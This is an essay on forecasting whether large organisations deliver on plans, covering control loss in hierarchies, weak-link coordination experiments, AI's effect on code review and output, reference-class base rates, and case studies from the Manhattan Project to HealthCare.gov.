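*Transmission control through organizational hierarchy*, a survey of 215 departments based on 2,363 questionnaires, is more useful because it covers real hierarchies. It distinguishes control of outputs (what people produce) from control of behaviour (how they do their work). Output control passed through three levels with relatively little loss, but behaviour control was hardly consistent from one level to the next, apparently because it depends on local conditions. If the same is true of single orders, "publish a safety report by 31 December" should be passed down a hierarchy with much less loss than "be frank about the model's weaknesses".

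Williamson's model also leaves out ties between colleagues at the same level, who can tell one another what the boss meant. The management theorist Henri Fayol called these ties gangplanks. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* uses a network model of influence to show that gangplanks can limit control loss, and that they help more when each superior has many subordinates. Superiors must still keep their influence over their direct subordinates, because colleagues who listen mainly to one another may drift together from what their superior wants. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates two other remedies, mentoring and dual hierarchies, in organisations with 3 to 11 levels.

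The model also leaves out refusal. Herbert Simon wrote in 1951 that workers let a boss choose their actions only within what he called an area of acceptance. When an order falls outside that area, a may drop to almost zero at a single level, however reliable the chain usually is. The model also counts every departure from the leader's intention as a loss. But if the chief executive's outline leaves out a risk that the researchers know about, a report that departs from the outline may be better.

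### Units that must act together

Even if every order arrives intact, the people who receive it may hold back because they doubt one another. The heads of research, legal and product may all want the safety report finished, but none of them will want to assign their best people to it if they expect another department to stall. This doubt can lead to a coordination failure, which economists study with the minimum-effort game, also called the weak-link game. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known experiments in 1990.

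*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes an experiment in which groups of 14 to 16 students repeatedly chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. In each round, a player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by choosing less than 7 when everyone else chooses 7, so the only reason to choose less is doubt about what the others will do.

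The students began with widely scattered choices, and within ten rounds 72% of them had dropped to 1. The experimenters then made effort free, and by the fifth round 96% were choosing 7. When the cost of effort came back, 84% were down to 1 within five rounds, even though they plainly understood the game and had just succeeded together. Fixed pairs playing for the same money did far better, with 90% of the players reaching 7 within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairs every round, the choices showed no clear trend.

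*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) puts these results together with those of other experiments on versions of the same game. The table shows what the groups were doing by the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Everyone chose 7 | At least one player chose 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
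| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

There are few large groups here, but the drop from two players to three is already steep. The product rule explains part of it. If each member is 95% reliable, two people succeed together 90% of the time and fourteen people 49% of the time.

The players' own doubts make coordination harder still. Suppose a player is deciding between 7 and 1, and there is a chance q that all the others choose 7 and otherwise at least one of them chooses 1. Choosing 7 pays 0.10 + 1.20q dollars on average and choosing 1 pays 0.70, so 7 is better only if q is more than one half. A player therefore needs to be just over 50% sure of one partner in a pair, but about 95% sure of each of the thirteen others in a group of fourteen. Anyone less sure than that lowers their effort, and the others see the result and start the next round with less confidence,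 a decline that the product rule leaves out.

Groups of nine behaved differently when their pay depended on the median effort instead of the lowest. They nearly always settled at the median they started with, instead of falling to the lowest effort level. A forecaster should therefore find out whether the slowest unit sets the result. A report that cannot appear until every department has supplied its chapter resembles the minimum-effort game. A recruitment drive that succeeds if most departments do reasonably well is closer to the median game.

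### Growing a group, and rescuing one

Real organisations ought to do better than the students, who had no boss and could not talk. But Weber cites experiments in which communication helped small groups while large ones still struggled. He was puzzled that firms with thousands of employees coordinate at all, and suspected that they manage it because of how they grew. Most started small, when coordination was easy, and newcomers learnt what to expect from the people already there.

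He tested the idea with groups of twelve. Five control groups played at full size for twelve rounds, and in all five the lowest effort fell to 1. Twelve other groups began with two players and grew to twelve over 22 rounds, nearly always by one person at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. In nine of these, the newcomers had seen the lowest effort in every earlier round. Five of the nine kept the minimum at 3 or higher for at least two rounds at full size, and three of those five had a minimum of 7, which none of the control groups achieved. In the other three groups, the newcomers did not know the history, and the minimum had fallen to 1 in all three by the time they had eight members.

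The statistical evidence is weak because there were so few groups. When Weber treated each session as one observation, the difference between the informed groups and the controls was significant only at about the 10% level, on a one-sided test. Coordination also broke down as several of the informed groups grew. In one, the players came to expect the minimum to fall by one whenever somebody joined, and some lowered their effort in anticipation. In a further experiment, Weber let a participant act as manager and choose how fast to grow the group. All four managers grew their groups too fast, and coordination broke down. Two started again more slowly and ended with twelve-player groups at minimums of 6 and 7.

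These results suggest that forecasters should consider how a team reached its present size. A group that has already published reports together and grown gradually deserves a higher probability of success than a task force assembled last month from five departments, even if the individuals are equally good. A merger or a sudden doubling of staff is a reason to expect trouble, particularly if the new people do not know how the existing staff worked.

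Slow growth does not help a group that is already large and failing to coordinate. Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied groups that had mostly failed to coordinate while the rewards for doing so were low. Raising the rewards improved coordination, but large increases worked no better than small ones. Once players had reached a higher level of effort, cutting the rewards again had little effect. The increase plausibly mattered mainly as a public signal that gave everyone a reason to expect more effort from the others. So if a company that has missed its last two deadlines announces a bonus for meeting the next one, the forecaster should raise the estimate somewhat, without giving much weight to the size of the bonus. This reasoning does not apply if the delay comes from a shortage of lawyers, because the experiments concern people who are able to do their part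 but hold back.

### Links, modules and headquarters

People who need to coordinate also have to talk to one another, and the number of possible conversations grows faster than the number of people. Among n people there are

n(n − 1)/2

possible pairs. Two people have one link, fourteen have 91 and a hundred have 4,950. Alex Komoroske, a former product manager at Google, describes what this feels like from inside in a slide presentation called *Coordination Headwind*. He argues that large companies slow down even when everyone in them is able, hard-working and well-meaning, because each project depends on so many others. Many employees of large companies recognise the description, but he offers it as a practitioner's account and it contains no measurements that a forecaster could use.

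Managers in large companies divide the work into modules so that most people need to coordinate only with their own team. If a hundred people form ten teams of ten, each team has 45 internal links, and one representative from each team can coordinate with the others through another 45. The total is 495, a tenth of the 4,950 links needed if everyone coordinated with everyone else. A central office that collects and passes on messages would need even fewer links, but relaying messages distorts them, as it does in a chain.

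Modules work when the teams can agree early on what each will hand to the others and then work separately. They are less useful for a new kind of task, where nobody yet knows where to draw the boundaries. They also don't make a plan more likely to succeed if it still needs every piece. If a team needs all seven of its members and each is 95% reliable, the team has a 0.70 chance of succeeding. The chance that two such teams both succeed is 0.49, the same as for one team of fourteen. If the company can go ahead with either team's work alone, the chance rises to 0.91. Similarly, a safety report is much more likely to come out if it can be published with one chapter marked "to follow".

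Divisions that make their own decisions can coordinate better than headquarters would, even when coordination matters a great deal, as long as their managers' interests are not too far apart. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Ricardo Alonso, Wouter Dessein and Niko Matouschek, 2008) shows this in a model with two division managers. Each manager knows their own local conditions, cares more about their own division than the other, and may misreport what they know. Headquarters cares about both divisions but depends on the managers' reports. As coordination becomes more important, the managers have more reason to exaggerate to headquarters, to pull a joint decision their way, but also more reason to be honest with each other, since each needs the other to predict what they will do.

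This result is theoretical and does not show how often real companies meet its conditions, but it casts doubt on the common inference that departments will coordinate better once a chief executive takes personal charge of a project. News of such a change is good evidence that the project now has attention and authority. Whether coordination improves depends on what the department heads tell the chief executive, and they may have been more candid with one another.

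### Whether AI tools change these costs

Nearly all of this research predates AI systems that can write software and documents. If such tools make coordination much easier, forecasts based on old project records will overestimate how long new plans take. The evidence so far comes mostly from programming, where records are unusually good. Programmers submit each change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague traditionally reviews before it goes in, so every pull request has a small clearance point.

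*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company whose management ordered it to double output with AI. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written changes were larger than others (a median of 66 lines against 41) and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, but they were just as likely to be accepted. Human reviewers had not become any faster, and the company kept up by letting a larger share of changes skip human review.

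It is less clear whether this did any harm. Reversals of earlier changes rose to 1.4 times their previous number per developer, but the total number of changes rose to 1.8 times, so a smaller proportion were reversed. That is mildly reassuring, though developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. Programmers disagree about how far to take the practice. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human deliberation as the bottleneck and another that wants people accountable at every step. StrongDM, a software company, forbids human review of code in its instructions for AI agents.

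The gains from AI coding tools look smaller when measured in finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code led developers to save 40% more changes. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan's account of the study, these developers started only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise.

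Demirer and colleagues explain the gap as a weak-link problem. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula with that elasticity, giving AI effort A and human effort H equal weight, is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A rises by 180%, from 1 to 2.8, while H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the example shows why a much better coding tool might add very little to what a company releases if people still have to decide what to build, check it and launch it.

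*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) finds an even smaller effect. It estimates that AI writes about 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised quarterly output, measured in online code contributions, by 3.6%. Earlier tools and a different way of measuring probably explain some of the difference. Both studies fit the view that the amount of text or code a tool produces is a poor guide to how much more an organisation finishes.

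A forecaster using older records should therefore adjust the time for each step separately. If a company's past safety reports took four weeks to write and eight to review and approve, and AI halves the writing time, the next one should take ten weeks instead of twelve. If the reviewers also receive longer drafts from several teams at once and take 20% longer, as they did with AI-written code, the total is 11.6 weeks, almost as long as before. The old record is a good starting point in both cases, but not if the company drops a human approval or gives it to an AI system, as happened with much of the code review. The plan then has different clearance points from the plans in the record. An announcement that staff now write twice as fast doesn't show whether the company has changed who must approve the work, so the forecaster should find that out before shortening an estimate because of AI.

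## Finding how often comparable plans succeed

In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster looks first at how similar projects turned out and only then at the details of the plan. The technique grew out of Oxford academic Bent Flyvbjerg's research on very large construction projects. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) contrasts it with the usual practice of estimating a project's budget by adding up the costs of its parts. Planners in Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Hong Kong have used it, and Daniel Kahneman thought no other advice did more to improve forecasts. Its main advantage is that the results of past projects reflect lawsuits, resignations and budget cuts, which nobody includes in a plan.

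### The procedure

The promised safety report can serve as the example again.

1. Define the class before looking at the success rate. Here it might be technology companies' public promises to publish a document by a stated date. A forecaster who tries several definitions and keeps the one with the most agreeable rate has learnt nothing from the records.

2. Collect the outcome of every case in the class. The forecaster has to start from the promises, because a search for published reports will miss the ones that companies quietly dropped. Suppose that of the 40 promises in the earlier example, companies kept 26 on time, kept six up to three months late, kept three later still, and never kept the other five.

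3. Place the new case in this distribution. With nothing else to go on, the report has a 65% chance of appearing by 31 December (26 of 40), an 80% chance of appearing by the end of March (32 of 40) and an 88% chance of ever appearing (35 of 40).

4. Adjust for what is unusual about the case. The adjustment should usually be small, because the people behind the 14 late or broken promises also had reasons to think that theirs was different. A good reason for a larger one is a feature that has gone with failure before. For example, the US Department of Defense has a fast-track route for new weapons, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) describes nine programmes that entered it with several immature technologies and then made little progress on them. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.)

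If the class is small, the raw rate is too extreme. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of success after s successes in n cases as

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds one success and one failure to the record before calculating the rate. For 26 successes in 40 cases, this gives 64%, close to the raw rate of 65%. For three successes in three cases, it gives 80% instead of 100%.

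### Finished, finished on time, finished as promised

Published success rates measure at least three things: whether an organisation completed a project at all, whether it did so on time, and whether the result was what it had promised. An organisation can do very well on one and badly on another.

NASA nearly always finishes the major projects it starts to build. GAO's *NASA* (2026) lists 52 major projects (those estimated to cost more than $250 million) since 2009 whose development has ended. NASA cancelled three of them and two more failed to reach orbit, which leaves 47, or 90%. The true rate is a little lower, because the list omits a cancelled electric aircraft project and anything NASA dropped before it began building.

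Local governments in Ghana have a much worse record with much simpler projects. Martin Williams's *The Political Economy of Unfinished Development Projects* (2017) uses a database of more than 14,000 small projects, such as schools and latrines, from 2011 to 2013. It estimates that the governments never completed a third of the projects they started, and that these unfinished projects consumed nearly a fifth of all local government investment. Williams attributes this to local politicians failing to agree on which communities should get projects, or to stick to the same spending priorities. A forecast based only on engineering difficulty would have wrongly predicted that these projects would do better than the spacecraft.

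The two records also differ in what a delay means. *Bricks-and-mortar institutions matter* (Williams, 2015) found that the Ghanaian projects seemed to get finished promptly or not at all. Suppose that builders finish 60 out of 100 projects in the first year and only seven after that. A project still unfinished after a year then has a 7 in 40 chance of completion, or about 18%, down from 67% at the start. At NASA, by contrast, projects that run years late often still fly. When a deadline passes, the forecaster therefore needs to know whether organisations of this kind tend to finish late or give up.

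On-time rates are easy to misread when they include unfinished projects. Of the 18 NASA projects in GAO's latest review, four finished during the review. One launched three months early and the other three were between 2.8 and 3.8 years late. That is one success in four, or 33% after Laplace's correction. This estimate is shaky, but it is a better guide than the 72% rate that comes from counting all 13 projects with no delay against their original schedule. Twelve of those 13 had not launched. NASA had cancelled one of the 12 and stopped or paused three more, and most of the rest had not had time to be late.

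The measured delay also depends on which schedule the forecaster uses. NASA's Orion capsule, which carries astronauts around the Moon, flew in April 2026, three years after the original date but less than two years after the revised date NASA set in 2021. Defence programmes sometimes keep the final date but delay the milestones that lead up to it, which GAO took as a sign that the final date was unrealistic.

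GAO also found that major weapons programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. This is the total time, so it doesn't show how far programmes run behind schedule. The title of Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) wrongly presents it as a delay, although the article quotes GAO correctly.

Laws often give government agencies deadlines for issuing regulations. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) remarked that scholars had paid surprisingly little attention to these deadlines. *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, reports Scott Atherley's estimate that agencies met fewer than half of the deadlines Congress set for new rules. By his count, they missed more than 1,400 between 1995 and 2014, which implies a total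 of somewhat under 3,000. They met almost 80% of the deadlines set by courts. Atherley blamed unrealistic dates and the lack of any penalty for missing them. The threat of a court order probably explains part of the gap, but judges may also set more realistic dates, or set them when agencies have already done much of the work.

Yackee and Yackee (2016) found that over forty years, agencies issued binding rules in response to only about four in ten legal authorisations to regulate. A law may allow an agency to act without requiring it to, so the authorisations that produced no rule were not necessarily failures.

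Flyvbjerg has compiled the best-known figures on whether projects deliver what their sponsors promised. His database holds more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* In a summary for the Next Big Idea Club, he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that nearly 48% of the projects finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% finished on budget, on time and with the expected benefits.

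The 0.5% counts only projects that met their budgets, schedules and promised benefits, though people often quote it as the share of big projects that delivered their benefits. The three figures don't show how many of the projects that missed their budget or schedule still delivered their benefits. Only the 8% that met both but fell short on benefits can be ruled out, so the share of all projects that delivered their benefits could be anything from 0.5% to 92%. The figures also don't show how many over-budget projects finished on time, so the share of all projects that finished on time could be anything from 8.5% to about 60%.

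The sample is large but unlikely to be random, because it includes only projects for which somebody recorded both what the sponsors expected and what happened. The categories also group a project that was a month late with one that was ten years late. Flyvbjerg has argued that sponsors underestimate costs to win approval, so the projects that get built tend to be those whose estimates look best. If he is right, his figures are a better guide to plans that had to compete for money than to a safety report whose date the company chose freely.

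Knowing the figures does not guarantee a good result either. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) notes that Flyvbjerg's team helped assess the risks of HS2, a British high-speed railway. The railway's cost has still doubled from the first estimate, and the government has cut parts of the route.

The average overrun can also mislead, because a few projects account for most of the excess cost. Among the 18 NASA projects, the median cost overrun is zero and the mean is 12%, but Orion's is 51%, and Orion alone accounts for 73% of the total overrun in dollars. The James Webb Space Telescope went 450% over budget. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* cites 2011 work in which Flyvbjerg and a colleague found similar results for major information technology programmes. Someone forecasting whether a project will cost more than twice its budget therefore has to count how often comparable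 projects did so, rather than rely on the average.

The table compares the records and adds a figure from GAO's *NASA* (2025), which covered 53 projects that had completed development or were in its final phase.

| Record | Cases | Definition of success | Share that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NASA projects (GAO) | 52 | Not cancelled, and reached orbit if that was the aim | 90% |
| Local projects in Ghana (Williams) | Over 14,000 | Completed once started | About 67% |
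| Powers to regulate (Yackee and Yackee) | Forty years of US statutes | Agency issued a binding rule | About 40% |
| Deadlines set by Congress (R Street Institute) | Under 3,000 | Agency met the deadline | Under 50% |
| NASA development costs (GAO) | 53 | Overrun of less than 15% | 57% |
| Large projects worldwide (Next Big Idea Club) | Over 16,000 | On budget | 48% |
| The same projects | Over 16,000 | On budget and on time | 8.5% |
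| The same projects | Over 16,000 | On budget, on time and with the promised benefits | 0.5% |

### One project, three forecasts

Suppose NASA starts work on a successor to Orion and commits to a first flight by April 2031, and someone asks a forecaster whether the project will succeed.

If success means that the capsule flies at some point, the forecaster can start from 90%, the share of NASA projects that worked. But this year NASA stopped or paused three of the six projects in development for its Moon programme, Artemis, so 80% seems more reasonable.

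If success means that it flies by April 2031, the forecaster starts with the 33% from the four projects that finished during GAO's review. Crewed spacecraft are unusually complicated, so they might lower that to 30%.

If success means that the capsule flies by April 2031, within its original budget and with every capability in the original plan, its probability must be below the 30% chance of flying by that date. The forecaster might estimate a 60% chance that a capsule that flies on time is also within budget, because delays are a common cause of overruns, and a 60% chance that a capsule that meets both targets has every planned capability. The probability of success is then 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 11%.

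The probability of success is thus 80% or 11%, depending on what the person asking meant by "success". Orion itself would have counted as a success under the first definition and a failure under the other two.

A programme can also deliver equipment that isn't useful. The US Army received nearly 10,000 augmented-vision headsets from one programme, but according to GAO they do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage. A forecaster who correctly judged the technology unsuitable, and therefore predicted that the Army would not receive the headsets, would have been wrong.

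### A base rate to avoid

Nobody has produced evidence for the claim, often repeated by consultants and academics, that 70% of organisational change programmes fail, so it is a poor prior for forecasting a reorganisation or a merger. In *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?* (2011), Mark Hughes examined five published versions of the claim and found no valid and reliable evidence for it. According to StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?*, the version most people cite is a 2000 *Harvard Business Review* article in which Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria called the figure a "brutal fact" and gave no source. In a book they edited the same year, Beer wrote of a "paucity of knowledge about change".

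Researchers continued to make the claim. Burnes and Jackson (2011), in *Success and failure in organizational change*, wrote that there was "substantial evidence" for it. Their paper appeared in the same journal and the same year as Hughes's article. Hughes (2022), in *Reflections*, recounts that the editors of a 2021 special issue of the journal *Human Relations* even cited his article in support of the view that most change initiatives fail. He asked for a correction, and the editorial office refused.

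In *Strategy implementation*, Cândido and Santos (2015) tried to find the true failure rate for business strategies. Published estimates ranged from 28% to 90% for strategies in general, and from 7% to 90% for particular kinds. Some researchers had measured whether a company put its strategy into practice, and others whether it then did well in the market. Most of the higher estimates came from consulting firms, which can use a high failure rate to sell their services. Cândido and Santos could not obtain several of the most quoted reports, even after sending more than 45 emails to firms, authors and people who had cited the reports. They concluded that nobody knows the rate, but a later article on strategy still cited them as the source for a failure rate of 50–90%.

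Even if somebody did find a 70% failure rate in some set of companies, it would be of little use without a list of the cases. The forecaster could not tell whether the programme in question was similar to them, or whether "failed" meant abandoned, late or disappointing. Ten comparable cases collected by hand are more useful. The standard error with so few is about 16 percentage points if the true rate is near 50%, but the forecaster knows which programmes were counted and what counted as failure.

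### Choosing between two reference classes

When more than one reference class is plausible, a forecaster can compare what usually causes failure in each with what threatens the present plan. If Congress has given an agency a deadline, the forecaster should start with a below 50% chance that the agency will meet it. If a court has since ordered the agency to meet the deadline, almost 80% is a better starting point, because somebody can now enforce it. The rule's subject, such as pesticides or AI, probably matters less than who can punish a delay.

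Government records may be useful for forecasting a private company's project. The Wall Street Journal's *'How Big Things Get Done' Review* (2023) notes that businesses in Flyvbjerg's database misjudged costs and risks as often as government agencies did. Within NASA, however, the type of project matters a great deal. GAO found in 2025 that three Artemis projects accounted for almost half of the total overruns of all 53 projects it examined, so a cost forecast for a new Moon lander based on all NASA projects would probably be too low.

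The difficulty is that the class that fits best is often tiny. Suppose the company that promised the safety report has made four such promises before and kept one on time. Its own rate is 25%, while the rate for the wider class of 40 promises is 65%. Instead of choosing one, the forecaster can combine them. If the company kept k of its own n promises, and the wider class has a rate p that the forecaster considers as informative as m of the company's own cases, the combined estimate is

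(k + mp)/(n + m)

With m = 6, this gives (1 + 6 × 0.65)/10, or 49%. If the company had kept five of 20 promises, the estimate would fall to 34%, because its own record would carry more weight. Choosing m takes judgement. It should be large when companies in the wider class behave similarly and small when they differ a lot.

Forecasters sometimes have to choose between older and more recent cases. The National Space Society's *Government Accountability Office released NASA Assessments of Selected Large-Scale Projects* summarises one of GAO's early reviews of NASA, which found significant cost or schedule growth in 10 of the 13 projects that NASA had begun to build. In the latest review, most projects reported none over the past year. The definitions differ, so this is weak evidence of improvement. Most of the older projects were also completed before 2025, when NASA lost nearly 22% of its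 civil servants, and 25 of its 36 major projects have reported effects from the cuts. The older cases still show how often spacecraft fail for technical reasons, but a forecaster should give them less weight when estimating how long NASA will take to build its next spacecraft.

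## Recognising when large organisations do carry out precise plans

Large projects have a poor record on average, but some organisations have carried out enormous plans almost on schedule. The Allies landed about 156,000 troops in Normandy on 6 June 1944, one day later than General Eisenhower had intended. Two American astronauts walked on the Moon in July 1969, five months before the deadline President Kennedy had set in 1961. A forecaster who had treated either as an average large project would have been badly wrong, so it matters whether anything visible beforehand distinguished them from other projects.

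### Four large successes

The table compares these two with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) takes its employment figures from the project's personnel records. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives the costs of the bomb and of Apollo, and *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, a NASA history, gives the size of the agency's workforce. The figures for Warp Speed come from GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

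| | Manhattan Project | Normandy landings | Apollo | Operation Warp Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | A usable atomic bomb, before Germany had one | An army ashore in France that could hold its ground | Astronauts on the Moon and safely back by the end of 1969 | 300 million doses of vaccine, the first by January 2021 |
| People | 125,310 at the peak, about 485,000 in all by August 1945 | About 156,000 landed on the first day | 433,000 across NASA and its contractors at the peak | No published headcount |
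| Organisations | Army engineers, universities, industrial firms | Armed forces of the United States, Britain, Canada and other allies | NASA, some 20,000 firms, about 200 universities | Two federal departments, six vaccine companies |
| Time | About three years to the first test | Just over a year of detailed planning | Eight years to the first landing | Seven months to the first vaccinations |
| Money at the time | $2.2 billion | Part of the general war budget | $19.4 billion | About $13 billion by the end of 2020 |
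| Who could decide | General Leslie Groves, with the president's backing | Eisenhower | NASA's central programme office | The two departments, until the doses reached the states |
| Rehearsed or built in parallel | Two bomb fuels, two bomb designs, three ways of enriching uranium | Full-scale exercises on English beaches, two artificial harbours | A series of test flights, the last of them a rehearsal of everything except the landing | Six vaccines of three types, with factories starting up during the trials |

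In all four, the people in charge kept the goal and changed much of the plan. The Manhattan Project hardly had a plan to begin with. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) recounts that in October 1942 Groves asked the Chicago physicists how accurately they knew how much material a bomb would need. He expected an error of 25 or 50%, but they said their estimate was right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. Nobody could say which method would work, so he pursued several at once, and his rule was to "build both" if one method was good and another promising.

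This saved the project in 1944. The laboratory at Los Alamos had put most of its effort into a "gun" that would fire one piece of plutonium into another. That spring, the first plutonium from a reactor turned out to split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, so a plutonium gun would fizzle before the two pieces met. The gun still suited uranium, but the separation plants were not producing enough enriched uranium for one. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had kept a small group working on implosion, a harder design that squeezes the plutonium with explosives. He reorganised the whole laboratory around it in two weeks. Groves also revived a method of enriching uranium that the project had discarded, and gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. By the spring of 1945 his engineers had stopped treating the three separation methods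 as rivals and were feeding the output of each into the next.

Lenfle credits the parallel approach with the project's success. *Lost Roots* makes a similar general claim about the founding projects of the 1940s and 50s, which later textbooks wrongly present as models of phased planning. But extra approaches soon cost more than they are worth. Economists at the RAND Corporation concluded in the 1950s that approaches beyond the third or fourth add little. If each has an independent 50% chance of working, a second raises the chance that at least one works by 25 percentage points and a fourth by only 6. The gain is smaller still if the same flaw could make them all fail.

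The project also missed its original completion date of 1944 and cost about fifteen times its original estimate of about $148 million. A forecaster in 1942 would have been right to predict that it would produce a bomb, but late and over budget.

The Allies found some of their mistakes while rehearsing the Normandy landings. In April 1944, German torpedo boats attacked an exercise off the Devon coast and killed at least 700 Americans. The survivors' reports led commanders to fix mismatched radio frequencies and train the men to wear their life jackets properly. On D-Day, the first troops at Utah beach landed more than a mile from their target, and the general with them decided to attack inland from there. Most of the amphibious tanks launched off one part of Omaha beach sank. The British and Canadians did not take all of Caen, an objective for the first day, until July. A storm in the third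 week of June wrecked one of the two artificial harbours, so crews unloaded supplies straight on to the sand. The army stayed ashore because it had enough men, ships and landing places to continue despite any one of these failures.

A fire killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967, and NASA flew nobody for more than 20 months while engineers rebuilt the capsule. When the lunar lander ran late in 1968, managers kept to the schedule by sending Apollo 8 round the Moon without one. People in the programme still disagreed, despite its central authority. *The Program Management Concept* describes engineers who resented scientists for adding instruments after the designs had been settled. NASA's leaders generally thought such rivalry useful because it made each side argue its case.

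Under Warp Speed, the government knowingly accepted waste by paying some companies to start manufacturing before trials had shown whether their vaccines worked. Two of the six vaccines had emergency authorisation by December 2020, while disappointing trial results delayed another. Production began slowly, with 63.7 million doses released by the end of January. That was a third of what the two authorised suppliers were to provide by the end of March. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) reports that weekly releases then rose from an average of 8 million to 24 million.

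The worst problems came after the doses left the factories. States often did not know how many they would get or when, and federal planners had left local health departments out of their exercises. The programme did well where it had authority, and less well where it depended on 64 states, cities and territories with other work to do. It also deserves only part of the credit for the speed, since Pfizer told GAO that it had accepted no government funding under its agreement, which was to supply finished doses. The government's priority orders for supplies were also starting to crowd out makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. Priority helps one programme partly by taking resources from others, so an organisation with ten top priorities can't give any of them the advantage Warp Speed had.

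### A small operation, and a famous chart

A much smaller example is Spider's Web, a covert Ukrainian operation carried out on 1 June 2025. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that it took a year, six months and nine days from the start of planning, and that it used 117 drones with a corresponding number of operators. Vasyl Maliuk, the head of Ukraine's security service, ran it and answered to Zelensky. The short chain of command and small group made precision easier, but preparation still took eighteen months. The number of operators excludes planners and suppliers, and all these figures come from a government that has good reason to promote its competence.

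Official accounts of good planning deserve suspicion even when the project really did succeed. In the late 1950s the US Navy's Special Projects Office developed Polaris, a missile that a submerged submarine could fire more than a thousand miles. It became famous for its planning system, PERT (the Program Evaluation and Review Technique). PERT sets out every task in a network and estimates how long each will take from an optimistic time a, a most likely time m and a pessimistic time b:

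expected time = (a + 4m + b)/6

A task that might take 4, 6 or 14 weeks gets an expected time of 7 weeks, and the slowest path through the network of tasks gives the finishing date.

In *The Polaris System Development*, Harvey Sapolsky (1972) found that PERT served as much to protect the programme from outside interference as to manage it. In a separate chapter on PERT, he goes further, saying that it had nothing directly to do with the missile's technical success and that the office cultivated the myth that it did. Laufer and Jeffrey (2014) quote his remark that it hardly mattered whether parts of the system worked or even existed, so long as "certain people for a certain period of time believed" in them. The belief kept auditors and comptrollers away and helped the office win money and priority.

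PERT may therefore have helped Polaris by giving the engineers room to work. But organisations that copied the charts without that protection got very little from them, and Sapolsky took their enthusiasm as a sign of how uncertain managers are about what works. A forecaster can make the same mistake by raising an estimate because a company has published a detailed roadmap. The roadmap shows that somebody wanted outsiders to feel confident. Evidence that is harder to stage deserves more weight, such as a working prototype or a record of when the company met earlier milestones.

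### Two failures with the president's attention

Operation Eagle Claw, the American attempt in April 1980 to rescue the hostages in Tehran, failed despite having priority and money. President Carter followed it closely, and the armed forces could draw on almost any equipment they wanted. The plan needed at least six working helicopters at a refuelling site in the Iranian desert. Eight set out, but two dropped out on the way and a third broke down at the site, so the commanders called off the mission. During the withdrawal, a helicopter hit a transport plane and eight men died.

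A review group under Admiral James Holloway concluded that planners should have sent at least ten helicopters. If each has an independent 80% chance of arriving fit to continue, the chance of having six or more is

P = Σ C(n, j) × 0.8ʲ × 0.2ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from 6 to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways of choosing j helicopters out of n. This is 80% with eight helicopters and 97% with ten. The independence is generous, since the same dust clouds troubled the whole formation, but two more machines would still have been cheap insurance. The group also found that the units had never rehearsed the whole operation together, partly because the planners kept them apart for the sake of secrecy, and that men at the desert site were unsure who was in charge.

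HealthCare.gov, the website where people in most states were to buy health insurance under President Obama's health care law, opened on 1 October 2013. Its builders had had more than three years since the law passed, and hundreds of millions of dollars. Six people enrolled on the first day, according to officials' notes. The federal health department's inspector general later counted 60 contracts with 33 companies and found that nobody had clearly been in charge. Contractors told Congress that testing of the complete system had begun only in the last two weeks before the site opened.

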